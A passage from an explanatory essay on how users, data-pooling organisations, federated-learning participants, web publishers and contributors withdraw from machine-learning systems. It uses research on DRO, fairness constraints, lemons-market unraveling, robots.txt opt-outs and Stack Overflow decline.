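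To include human reactions, Hashimoto and colleagues built text autocomplete systems from 366,361 tweets in two dialects, African-American English and Standard American English. African-American English made up between 10 and 90 percent of the tweets in each of five mixtures. They trained two simple next-word models on each mixture, one by minimizing average loss and one by DRO. They then paid 1,000 online workers to copy ten tweets each in one of the dialects, with suggestions from one of the models. The workers rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and said whether they would keep using such a system.

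The researchers put the workers' answers into the retention equation. DRO raised the minority's median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 and its retention from 0.7 to 0.85, and it lowered both only slightly for the majority. A live experiment over many rounds would have been too expensive, so the study measured how people react to a model trained on a given mixture and simulated everything that followed, including the departures. The workers were also copying an assigned dialect, which was not necessarily their own.

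DRO does not reliably distinguish a neglected minority from bad data. An attacker can submit strange examples that look like a high-loss group, and DRO will give them extra weight. It can also give extra weight to unusually hard cases within a group that the model already serves well. Hashimoto and colleagues consider it unsuitable for decisions on loans, criminality or admissions, because the groups it protects may not be those that have suffered discrimination.

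### Fairness constraints and retention

Developers who do know each user's group might impose a fairness constraint, which requires the model to treat the groups equally by some measure. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (Zhang, Tekin and colleagues, 2019) shows that several popular constraints can drive users away.

The same kind of equation describes how their users arrive and leave. The model gives each person a score and accepts those above a threshold, which may differ between groups. Without a constraint, developers could choose the best threshold for each group separately, and the size of one group would not affect the other. A constraint ties the thresholds together, and the compromise with the lowest average loss favours the larger group.

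Zhang and colleagues examine three such constraints, which require equal thresholds, equal false-positive rates and equal acceptance rates. They assume that users leave because of errors and that the distributions of scores have a certain shape. Under each of the three constraints, a group that begins to lose share then keeps losing it, until the sizes settle at

size of A / size of B = (arrivals to A / arrivals to B) × (share of B that leaves / share of A that leaves)

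If arrivals are equal but 5 percent of A and 50 percent of B leave in each round, A ends up ten times as large as B.

A constraint that equalises the groups' losses avoids this, because equal losses lead to equal rates of departure. But it may do so by making the model worse for the better-served group. Suppose the lowest possible error rates are 10 percent for A and 20 percent for B, 1,000 people join each group per round, and the fraction of each group that leaves per round equals its error rate. If each group has its own threshold, A settles at 10,000 users and B at 5,000. B's error rate can't go below 20 percent, so the constraint raises A's to match. A then settles at 5,000 users, half as many as before, while B stays at 5,000.

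Zhang and colleagues conclude that a constraint has to equalise whatever makes people leave. If loan applicants go elsewhere after a refusal, for instance, equal acceptance rates could keep retention equal while equal error rates might not. They show how to derive a suitable constraint from a known model of departures, but acknowledge that developers rarely know fully why users leave. In their tests, which used artificial data and a standard data set on personal income, the retention equation generated all the departures.

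### Organisations that pool data of hidden quality

Capitaine, Boursier and colleagues (2024), in *Unravelling in Collaborative Learning*, apply Akerlof's argument to organisations that train a model together. Each organisation can collect samples, at a cost, but its data differ somewhat from the data on which everyone wants the model to perform well. With high probability, a model trained on n samples has an error no higher than

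best possible error + 2 × (α / (1 + n)^γ + β + θ)

Here θ, the bias of the data, is the largest gap between any candidate model's error on the organisation's data and its error on the target data. The constants α, β and γ depend on the type of model. More samples shrink the first term in the brackets but do not reduce θ. In a pool, n is the total number of samples and θ is the average bias, weighted by how many samples each organisation contributes.

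The outside option is to train alone. All organisations would then collect the same number of samples, because an extra sample reduces the error bound equally for each. But an organisation with lower bias would get a better model, so its outside option is worth more, just as keeping a good car is worth more than keeping a bad one.

A pool can still substantially reduce both the samples its members need and their error bound. Suppose α is 1, γ is 0.5, and an organisation would collect up to a million samples to reduce its error by one unit. On its own, it would collect 9,999 samples. Eight organisations with nearly equal data would need 39,999 in total, about half of what they would collect separately, and the part of the error bound that depends on sample size would fall from 0.02 to 0.01.

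An aggregator, a central body that wants the greatest total benefit, organises the pool and may not leave any member worse off than it would be alone. If the aggregator knows everyone's bias, the best arrangement admits all the organisations and gives all of them the model, but collects samples only from those with the best data. In a slightly simplified version of the arrangement, the aggregator asks each contributor for

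average contribution + 2 × (value of accuracy / cost of a sample) × (own bias − contributors' average bias)

A contributor with better data gets a smaller request, because its better outside option limits how much it will do for the pool.

Suppose that only the organisations know their own bias and the aggregator simply asks them for it. If the ratio in the formula is 100,000 and there are four contributors, an organisation that claims a bias 0.01 lower than the truth is asked for 1,500 fewer samples, and each of the others is asked for 500 more. Every contributor therefore claims the lowest possible bias.

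These claims cancel out in the requests but not in the benefits. The aggregator asks each contributor for as many samples as an organisation of the claimed quality would give before it preferred to leave. A contributor's gain from staying, compared with training alone, is then proportional to

its own exaggeration − the contributors' average exaggeration

A participant that exaggerates the quality of its data saves itself work, but when everyone exaggerates, the pooled data are worse than promised. If all participants claim the same quality, the one with the best data has exaggerated least, so it loses by staying in the pool.

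Suppose five organisations have biases of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 percentage points, and the aggregator collects equally from each. The average bias is 3, so the organisations at 1 and 2 do better alone and leave. This raises the average to 4, so the organisation at 3 leaves. The average then rises to 4.5 and the organisation at 4 leaves, so only the most biased one remains. The cars in the five-item market disappeared in the same order, and the Price equation gives the same covariance of −1 for the first round of departures.

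Capitaine and colleagues' Theorem 2 covers every pure Nash equilibrium, meaning every outcome in which each organisation settles on one definite action and none can gain by changing its action alone. At each of these equilibria, the coalition is either empty or contains only the organisation with the worst data. The proof shows that no contributor can have exaggerated its data quality less than the average, so all contributors must have exaggerated equally. They must also all have claimed the best possible quality. Since their true qualities differ, both conditions can hold only if there is a single contributor.

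This setting meets all five conditions of a lemons market, with access to the shared model in place of a price. Like Akerlof's model, the theorem describes the equilibrium but not the steps towards it. The organisations keep their data and can still train models, but they lose the savings and accuracy a pool would have given them.

A different model of repeated participation gives a less drastic result. *Incentive Analysis for Agent Participation in Federated Learning* (2025) finds an equilibrium in which participants with similar data quality stay together, while those whose data differ too much from the pool's may prefer to train their own models.

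### Payments and checks on a small sample

One remedy is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, a standard payment scheme in economic theory. Each participant pays for any loss its presence causes the others and is paid for any benefit. An organisation whose data raise the others' combined welfare by 5 units receives 5 units. Each participant's interest then matches the group's, so it has no reason to lie or leave. Capitaine and colleagues prove that at least one participant would have to receive a payment. An aggregator without money cannot provide one, because it can only take something away, for example by handing out a less accurate model.

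Their own remedy uses no money. The aggregator ignores what organisations claim and asks each one that joins for a few samples, too few to deter anyone. It uses these to estimate each organisation's bias, then decides how many more samples to request from each. To allow for error, it sets each organisation's request as if that organisation's data were slightly better than estimated and everyone else's slightly worse, so it is unlikely to ask for too much. They prove (Theorem 3) that, with high probability, no organisation can then gain by leaving if all the others stay.

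Estimating the bias also requires some samples from the target data. For a task with two classes, the aggregator swaps the labels on an organisation's samples, mixes them with the target samples and trains a classifier on the mixture. If the organisation's data match the target, no classifier can do well on both sets, because the right answers for one are wrong for the other. The better the classifier does on the mixture, the higher the organisation's bias must be.

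The guarantee depends on the small sample being a fair draw from the organisation's data. An organisation that chose its best samples for the check and sent worse ones later would defeat the guarantee. Part of the margin of error depends on the complexity of the candidate models and does not shrink with more samples, so the guarantee may be too loose to help with very flexible models. The theorem also assumes that all organisations make the same trade-off between accuracy and cost. It does not rule out other equilibria, or several organisations leaving together to form a smaller pool.

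More recent proposals combine the two remedies or address their weak points. In *Buying Data of Unknown Quality* (2026), an auction uses the sellers' stated prices and qualities to set the payment and the number of samples, and the buyer then tests the delivered data against the winner's claim. A stronger test makes exaggeration less profitable for sellers. *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning* (2026) warns that data owners who know exactly how a project values data can inflate their results, so the valuation must use some information that none of them has.

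### Participants who leave once they are satisfied

In federated learning, participants keep their data and send a server the gradients they compute from it. The server averages these, updates a shared model and sends it back. A participant who leaves removes their gradient from the average, so exit affects the gradient step almost directly.

*On the Effect of Defections in Federated Learning and How to Prevent Them* (Han, Patel and colleagues, 2023) studies participants, such as hospitals, that only want a model good enough for their own patients. Each round uses some of their resources, so they leave for good once their loss is below a target. In one experiment with small images, the model's average accuracy peaked at about 46 percent before anyone left and had dropped to about 22 percent after 500 iterations.

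Suppose a model has two parameters, x and y. Participant 1's loss is |y|, and participant 2's loss is |x − y|, so both losses are 0 when x = y = 0. Training starts at x = 2 and y = 1, where each loss is 1. The average gradient lowers x and does not change y, so participant 2's loss reaches its target first, near x = 1 and y = 1, and participant 2 leaves. The server then follows only participant 1's gradient, which lowers y to 0. This satisfies participant 1 but raises participant 2's loss back to 1.

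If every model that satisfies one participant also satisfies a second, the second can leave without doing harm. But Han and colleagues prove that when the server weights all gradients equally, no choice of step sizes and starting point guarantees that it will avoid harmful departures.

Their alternative predicts which participants are about to be satisfied and removes from the update any component that would change those participants' losses. In the example, once participant 2 was close to its target, the server would lower x and y by the same amount. This would reduce participant 1's loss while keeping participant 2 just short of its target. The method keeps participants in the pool by withholding a good enough model until nearly all of them can have one.

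The proof assumes bowl-shaped losses, exact gradients, a model that suits every participant, and participants whose gradients are never redundant. It doesn't establish how long training will take. In a test with two participants, one left at around iteration 130 under ordinary averaging and accuracy then decayed, while both stayed under the new method.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Most of the newer work on departures still uses simulated participants. *Strategic Incentivization for Locally Differentially Private Federated Learning* (2025) simulated three clients who leave when the burden of taking part outweighs the benefit. They left after round 10 in one version and round 42 in another, and their accuracy fell sharply because they no longer received one another's updates. With an incentive scheme, they stayed to the end. *Federated Learning by Utility-Constrained Stochastic Aggregation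 for Improving Rational Participation* (2026) varies the weights on participants' updates to make staying worthwhile. More variation supports participation but moves training further from an equal average of the updates.

A participant's departure does less damage if others hold similar data. In experiments with 4 to 10 participants, *Analyzing the Impact of Participant Failures in Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (2025) found that the remaining participants could make up for the missing information when their data were similar. By the same reasoning, a participant with rare data is the hardest to replace, even if its data are no better than anyone else's.

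Under privacy rules, participants can lose less by leaving the training pool than they do in Capitaine and colleagues' model. Goetze, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) note in *FLOSS* that modern privacy agreements often let people keep using a service while refusing to share their data. These people lose nothing by leaving, but their missing data can bias the trained model. Goetze and colleagues' correction for this bias reduced the damage in simulations.

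There is much less evidence from real participants. Theories of exit depend on the point at which each participant would rather leave, and *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning* (2025) acknowledges that nobody can observe these thresholds directly in a working system. The closest measurement comes from *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), which compared first-day feedback from users of Meta AI, Meta's chatbot, with whether they were still active one to two weeks later. When the share of thumbs-down ratings was 10 percentage points higher, the odds of staying were 7 percent lower. If 50 percent of users would otherwise stay, that corresponds to about 48 percent staying.

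This correlation supports one link in Hashimoto and colleagues' loop, that dissatisfied users are less likely to remain. It could still have other causes, even though the researchers adjusted for how much people used the chatbot on the first day. The analysis also does not follow separate groups or test whether a model retrained without the departed users was worse for people like them.

### Who leaves, and what happens to the rest?

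| Setting | Who leaves first | Why they leave | Effect on those who stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users of a shared model | The worst-served group | The model makes too many errors for them | The model suits them better |
| Organisations that pool data | Owners of the best data | They do better alone | The pooled data get worse |
| Participants with a target | Those who reach it first | Further rounds cost them effort for no gain | They lose the leavers' data and may have more work |

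Only the organisations that pool data form a lemons market. The users at −1 and +1 also share one product on the same terms, and their departures lead to more departures. But each departure from the smaller group improves the model for the larger one, which then has less reason to leave. The process ends with one well-served group, whereas a lemons market can end with no participants. Satisfied participants in federated learning do not leave for a better offer, and their data may be good or bad.

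In all three settings, decisions made outside the gradient step keep the damage going. Removing the choice to leave stops it, even if the developers train exactly as before. If a fixed 37 percent of each group of users stayed regardless of their losses, the groups would return to equal size while the developers kept minimising the average loss. If the five organisations had to remain, their average bias would stay at 3 points. If participant 2 had to finish the training, repeated small steps along the average gradient would bring x and y close to 0, which suits both participants.

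## Are the best sources of training data withdrawing?

In theory, a pool of data can unravel until only the organisation with the worst data remains. This could happen in practice to the supply of training data for large AI models, because publishers can refuse access and AI companies now pay some of them. Many well-known sources have refused since 2023, but whether the supply is unraveling also depends on which sources leave and how buyers change their offers afterwards.

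### The audit of website permissions

Developers collect web text with crawlers, programs that fetch pages automatically. A site's owner can use a file called robots.txt to say which crawlers may fetch which pages, but compliance is voluntary. The best-known crawlers include GPTBot, which OpenAI runs, and CCBot, which collects pages for Common Crawl, a public archive that many developers use for training.

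*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) audited 14,000 web domains that supplied text to three open training sets, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. About 4,000 were the largest sources, and the other 10,000 were a random sample. The study used archived copies to track the sites' rules from 2016 to April 2024. It counted a site's text as restricted if the site's robots.txt file barred at least one of several organisations' crawlers from the whole site.

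| Text | Restricted in 2023 | Restricted in April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All text in the three training sets | about 1% | 5–7% |
| Text from the largest sources | under 3% | 20–33% |
| News text from the largest sources | 3% | nearly 45% |

This definition overstates the loss to any one developer. Among C4's largest sources, site owners barred OpenAI from 25.9 percent of the text, Google's AI crawler from 9.8 percent, and Meta from 4.1 percent. Developers also keep the pages they collected earlier, so they mainly lose access to newer text.

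The largest sources were much more likely than the random sample to restrict crawlers (26.5 percent compared with 3.4 percent) and to have a paywall (24.6 percent compared with 1.6 percent). Longpre and colleagues think the restrictions probably fall on higher-quality material, but they did not measure quality directly. The paywalls suggest that these sites have a valuable outside option, since a publisher with paying readers has more to lose if a chatbot gives away the content of its articles.

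### Recent counts and platform defaults

More recent counts depend heavily on which sites they include. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) found that 10.6 percent of the million most popular sites blocked GPTBot completely, compared with 25.2 percent of the top thousand. *State of Web Access 2026* (2026), by Zyte, which sells web-scraping services, reports that 12.7 percent of top sites block AI crawlers by name and another 27.2 percent block all bots.

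Ordinary sites opt out much less often. In *Who sets the consent signal?*, Lawenda (2026) checked 3.4 million sites in Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany in October 2026. The share that opted out of AI training ranged from 0.7 percent in Germany to 3.8 percent in the Czech Republic. The lists of sites came from Common Crawl, so they missed many sites that block its crawler. In a random sample from the Slovak domain registry, 4.3 percent of sites opted out, compared with 2.9 percent of those on Common Crawl's Slovak list.

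Many owners did not choose to opt out themselves. Shoptet, a platform for online shops, adds an opt-out to its customers' robots.txt files unless they change the setting. This default produced 78 percent of the Czech opt-outs. When owners had to switch on an opt-out, at most 2.1 percent did so. A shop that withdraws by default has not compared an offer with its outside option, so its withdrawal is weak evidence about the quality of its text.

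### Does refusal rise with quality?

News sites provide a more direct test, because independent reviewers rate their accuracy. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites, using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check. Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0 percent of the reputable ones completely barred at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1 percent of the misinformation sites. Popularity does not fully explain the gap, because 10 of 14 misinformation sites among the 10,000 most visited sites did not completely bar any AI crawler.

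Suppose a collection of news text is 90 percent reputable and 10 percent misinformation. In May 2025, 52.5 percent of reputable sites and 4.8 percent of misinformation sites barred OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot. If OpenAI complied and sites within each group supplied equal amounts of text, misinformation would rise to about 18 percent of the remaining text. Quality and growth in share would then have the negative covariance that unraveling requires.

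However, sites can also refuse a crawler's requests directly, whatever their robots.txt file says. When Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues sent requests under the name of Anthropic's ClaudeBot, about a quarter of reputable sites refused them, and so did about a quarter of misinformation sites. When they used the name Anthropic-AI, 18.0 percent of reputable sites and 10.2 percent of misinformation sites refused. The two groups therefore differ much less in the requests they refuse than in the rules they publish in robots.txt.

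Developers, who are the buyers here, can also see much of the difference in quality. They can use the same ratings as the researchers to leave out misinformation sites, and the makers of all three training sets that Longpre and colleagues audited already filtered out low-quality pages. A developer that filters well would still lose reputable text, but would not have to accept a larger share of low-quality text as a result.

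Price also works differently here than in a lemons market. AI companies used to take most web text without paying, so good and bad sites alike received nothing. The price was already zero and could not fall when reputable sites withdrew, so the continued rise in refusals must have another cause.

### Do crawlers obey?

A refusal removes a site from the pool of training data only if crawlers respect it. TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* reports that 13.26 percent of AI bots' requests bypassed robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, up from about 3.3 percent. Digiday reports that TollBit's figure rose to 30 percent in the last quarter of that year. TollBit sells tools that charge bots for access, so it has a commercial interest in the problem.

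These figures cover more than the collection of training data, because some bots fetch pages to answer users' questions. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT's Fetch Bot*, OpenAI says robots.txt may not apply to such bots because a person requested the page, while Anthropic says all its bots respect the file. TollBit counts any request for a forbidden page as a bypass. In the first half of 2026, about 15 percent of the page-fetching bots it identified reached forbidden pages on European sites. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues cite earlier research showing that the major AI crawlers claiming to respect robots.txt generally do.

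Sites also risk disappearing from Google's search results if they block its main crawler, which collects pages for both search and AI (The Next Web, 2026). Some owners who object to AI training may therefore leave their pages available for it, whatever the quality of their content.

### What are publishers offered?

Large publishers can negotiate licences. According to IT Brief New Zealand, the internet company Cloudflare counted more than 50 major agreements between publishers and AI platforms in a year. A negotiated price can reflect the value of one publisher's work, so it need not be a pooled price.

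Cloudflare has tried to create a market for smaller sites too, through a pay-per-crawl scheme it introduced in 2025. A site's owner can admit a crawler free, block it or charge it. The charge is the same for every page, although some articles are worth much more than others. *Pay-Per-Crawl Pricing for AI* (2026) found large differences in how often AI crawlers visited articles on HardwareLuxx, a technology site, even within the same category. Transaction data did not yet exist for most publishers, so the study assumed a value of 0.4 cents per visit, which made the median article worth 2 cents.

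A flat price could in principle drive out good pages. Suppose a site has three pages, worth 1, 2 and 9 cents to an AI company that can't tell them apart before paying. The company would pay the average, 4 cents, for each page. If selling the best page costs the owner 6 cents in lost advertising, she will withhold it. The other two are worth 1.5 cents on average, so the company lowers its offer to 1.5 cents, and she will withhold the 2-cent page too if selling it costs her more than that.

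But if the company can recognise valuable pages, for example from an earlier visit, it will buy the best page at a flat price of 4 cents and skip the others. Also, unlike someone selling a car, the owner keeps her article after selling access to it. A better article gives her more reason to refuse a sale only if it would lose more readers or other income when AI companies use it.

By July 2026, Cloudflare had added a system in which site owners set a minimum price and AI crawlers set a maximum bid (Semafor, *Cloudflare puts prices on AI scraping*, 2026). It was also moving towards paying publishers when AI companies use their content. Cloudflare's *Making AI search smarter* explains that a company might crawl a page once and cite it in thousands of answers, or crawl it repeatedly and never use it. Cloudflare's *Pay Per Use* (2026) announced the new scheme as a beta test on 30 September. The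 scheme bases payment on the uses that AI companies report.

Payment by use rewards content that AI companies find useful, and usefulness tracks quality more closely than visit counts do. It also puts the publisher at an information disadvantage, because the AI company knows how often it used an article and the publisher has to rely on the company's report.

Some evidence suggests that withdrawal raises prices instead of lowering them. In Press Gazette's *Cloudflare says bot blocking is fuelling publisher AI deals*, the chief executive of the publisher People Inc credits blocking bots with getting AI companies to negotiate. A Cloudflare executive says other Cloudflare customers have used blocking to negotiate better deals. Both have reasons to promote this view, since Cloudflare sells the blocking tools and the chief executive was speaking to investors.

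Still, their account fits how these deals work. Unlike a car buyer, an AI company knows which publisher has blocked it and can offer that publisher more. Some news outlets block all the popular AI crawlers except one whose operator has a licence.

### Contributions to Stack Overflow

People also withdraw when they stop writing. Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2023) found in *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* that weekly posts on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, fell from around 60,000 to 40,000 within six months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They compared this with activity on similar platforms and attributed a 15.6 percent drop to ChatGPT, an estimate they raised to 25 percent in their 2024 version. *LLMs and Stack Overflow Discussions* (2024) found that answers fell by 22 percent and questions with an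 accepted answer by 26 percent.

The best contributions do not seem to have disappeared first. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found no significant change in the votes that posts received, their measure of quality. Later, the remaining questions became harder. According to *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (2026), basic questions fell from about 33 percent of the total before ChatGPT to 6.7 percent three years after its release, while advanced questions rose from about 13 to 58 percent.

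Experienced contributors also seem to have stayed longer, whereas in a lemons market the best sellers leave first. *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) cites research in which the decline was concentrated among newer users, which raised the average expertise behind the remaining posts.

The average can rise without the site supplying more good material. With those shares, the number of advanced questions would have fallen if the total number of questions had dropped by more than about 77 percent. Difficulty is also only one part of quality, since a hard question may get no good answer.

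Stack Overflow does not pay its contributors a price that could fall with average quality, and its votes give developers some information about each post. The simplest explanation for the decline is that people now ask chatbots the questions they used to post. But *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) estimated a 5.1 percent increase in posts in Reddit communities whose questions a chatbot could answer. The uncertainty interval included zero but excluded declines of more than 3.4 percent.

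### Paid annotators

The market for annotators, the people paid to label data, meets more of the conditions for unraveling. A client often offers all workers the same rate before knowing who will be careful. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) paid 41 crowdworkers $40.98 per 100 examples but had to discard the work of 23 of them, so 100 usable examples cost $93.33. Local students cost $68.75 per 100 examples. They were right 80.8 percent of the time, compared with 68.5 percent for crowdworkers who described themselves as experts in English, but the sample was too small for the difference to be statistically significant.

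Suppose a client will pay at most $93.33 for 100 usable examples. If 44 percent of the examples she buys are usable, she can offer about $41 per 100. If the usable share falls to 30 percent, she can offer only $28. If careful workers then left for better-paid jobs, the usable share would fall again and the market could unravel as Akerlof described.

The discarded work shows that quality was hard to judge in advance, but not that low pay had driven careful workers away. The same people might have worked more carefully for more money, or some might have used a chatbot to finish faster. Both would be hidden action, and a client who mistook them for adverse selection might raise pay without improving the work. Clients can also avoid paying everyone the same pooled price by testing workers first and paying reliable ones more.

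### Other explanations for withdrawal

| Explanation | Who should withdraw first | What should bring them back |
|---|---|---|
| Unraveling | Better sources that face a pooled price | A higher price or reliable evidence of quality |
| Copyright disputes | Owners who object to unlicensed use | A licence or a legal settlement |
| Lost traffic | Sites that lose readers to AI answers | More visitors or payment for those lost |
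| Substitution by AI | People whose questions a chatbot can answer | Questions that chatbots answer badly |
| Platform defaults | Customers of the same platform | A change in the default |

The timing of several withdrawals fits these other explanations better than unraveling. The share of reputable news sites that barred at least one AI crawler rose from 23 to 50 percent between September 2023 and January 2024, soon after OpenAI announced GPTBot and during a public dispute over copyright. In July 2024, a month after reports that Perplexity's crawler ignored robots.txt, 26 sites that had given it partial access barred it completely. Shoptet's opt-out appeared on 23 of 25 sampled shops between August and September 2026, which suggests a single update by the platform.

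Lost traffic gives publishers another reason to withdraw. Digiday's *European publishers are getting hit harder by AI bot scraping, report finds* cites TollBit data showing that European sites received one human visitor from AI apps for every 150 bot visits in the first quarter of 2026, and one for every 227 in the second. But of the million most popular sites, 10.6 percent blocked the training crawler GPTBot, while only 6.5 percent blocked ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages for answers. Owners may worry more about training than about lost traffic, or they may tolerate ChatGPT-User because it can send them readers.

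To separate these causes, researchers would need to follow the same sources over time and record independent ratings of their quality, the prices they were offered, how many visitors AI services sent them, any legal disputes, and who set their crawler rules. If the market were unraveling, the best sources would leave first, buyers would then lower their offers to the rest, and the next best would leave in response.

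An AI company could test the role of price more directly by offering randomly chosen publishers different rates for the same use. If low rates cause withdrawal, more publishers should accept the higher rates, and the better ones should hold out for more. If most refusals come from unchanged platform defaults, the rate would make little difference. A similar experiment with annotators could vary pay and use hidden test questions to measure who leaves and whether those who stay become less careful.
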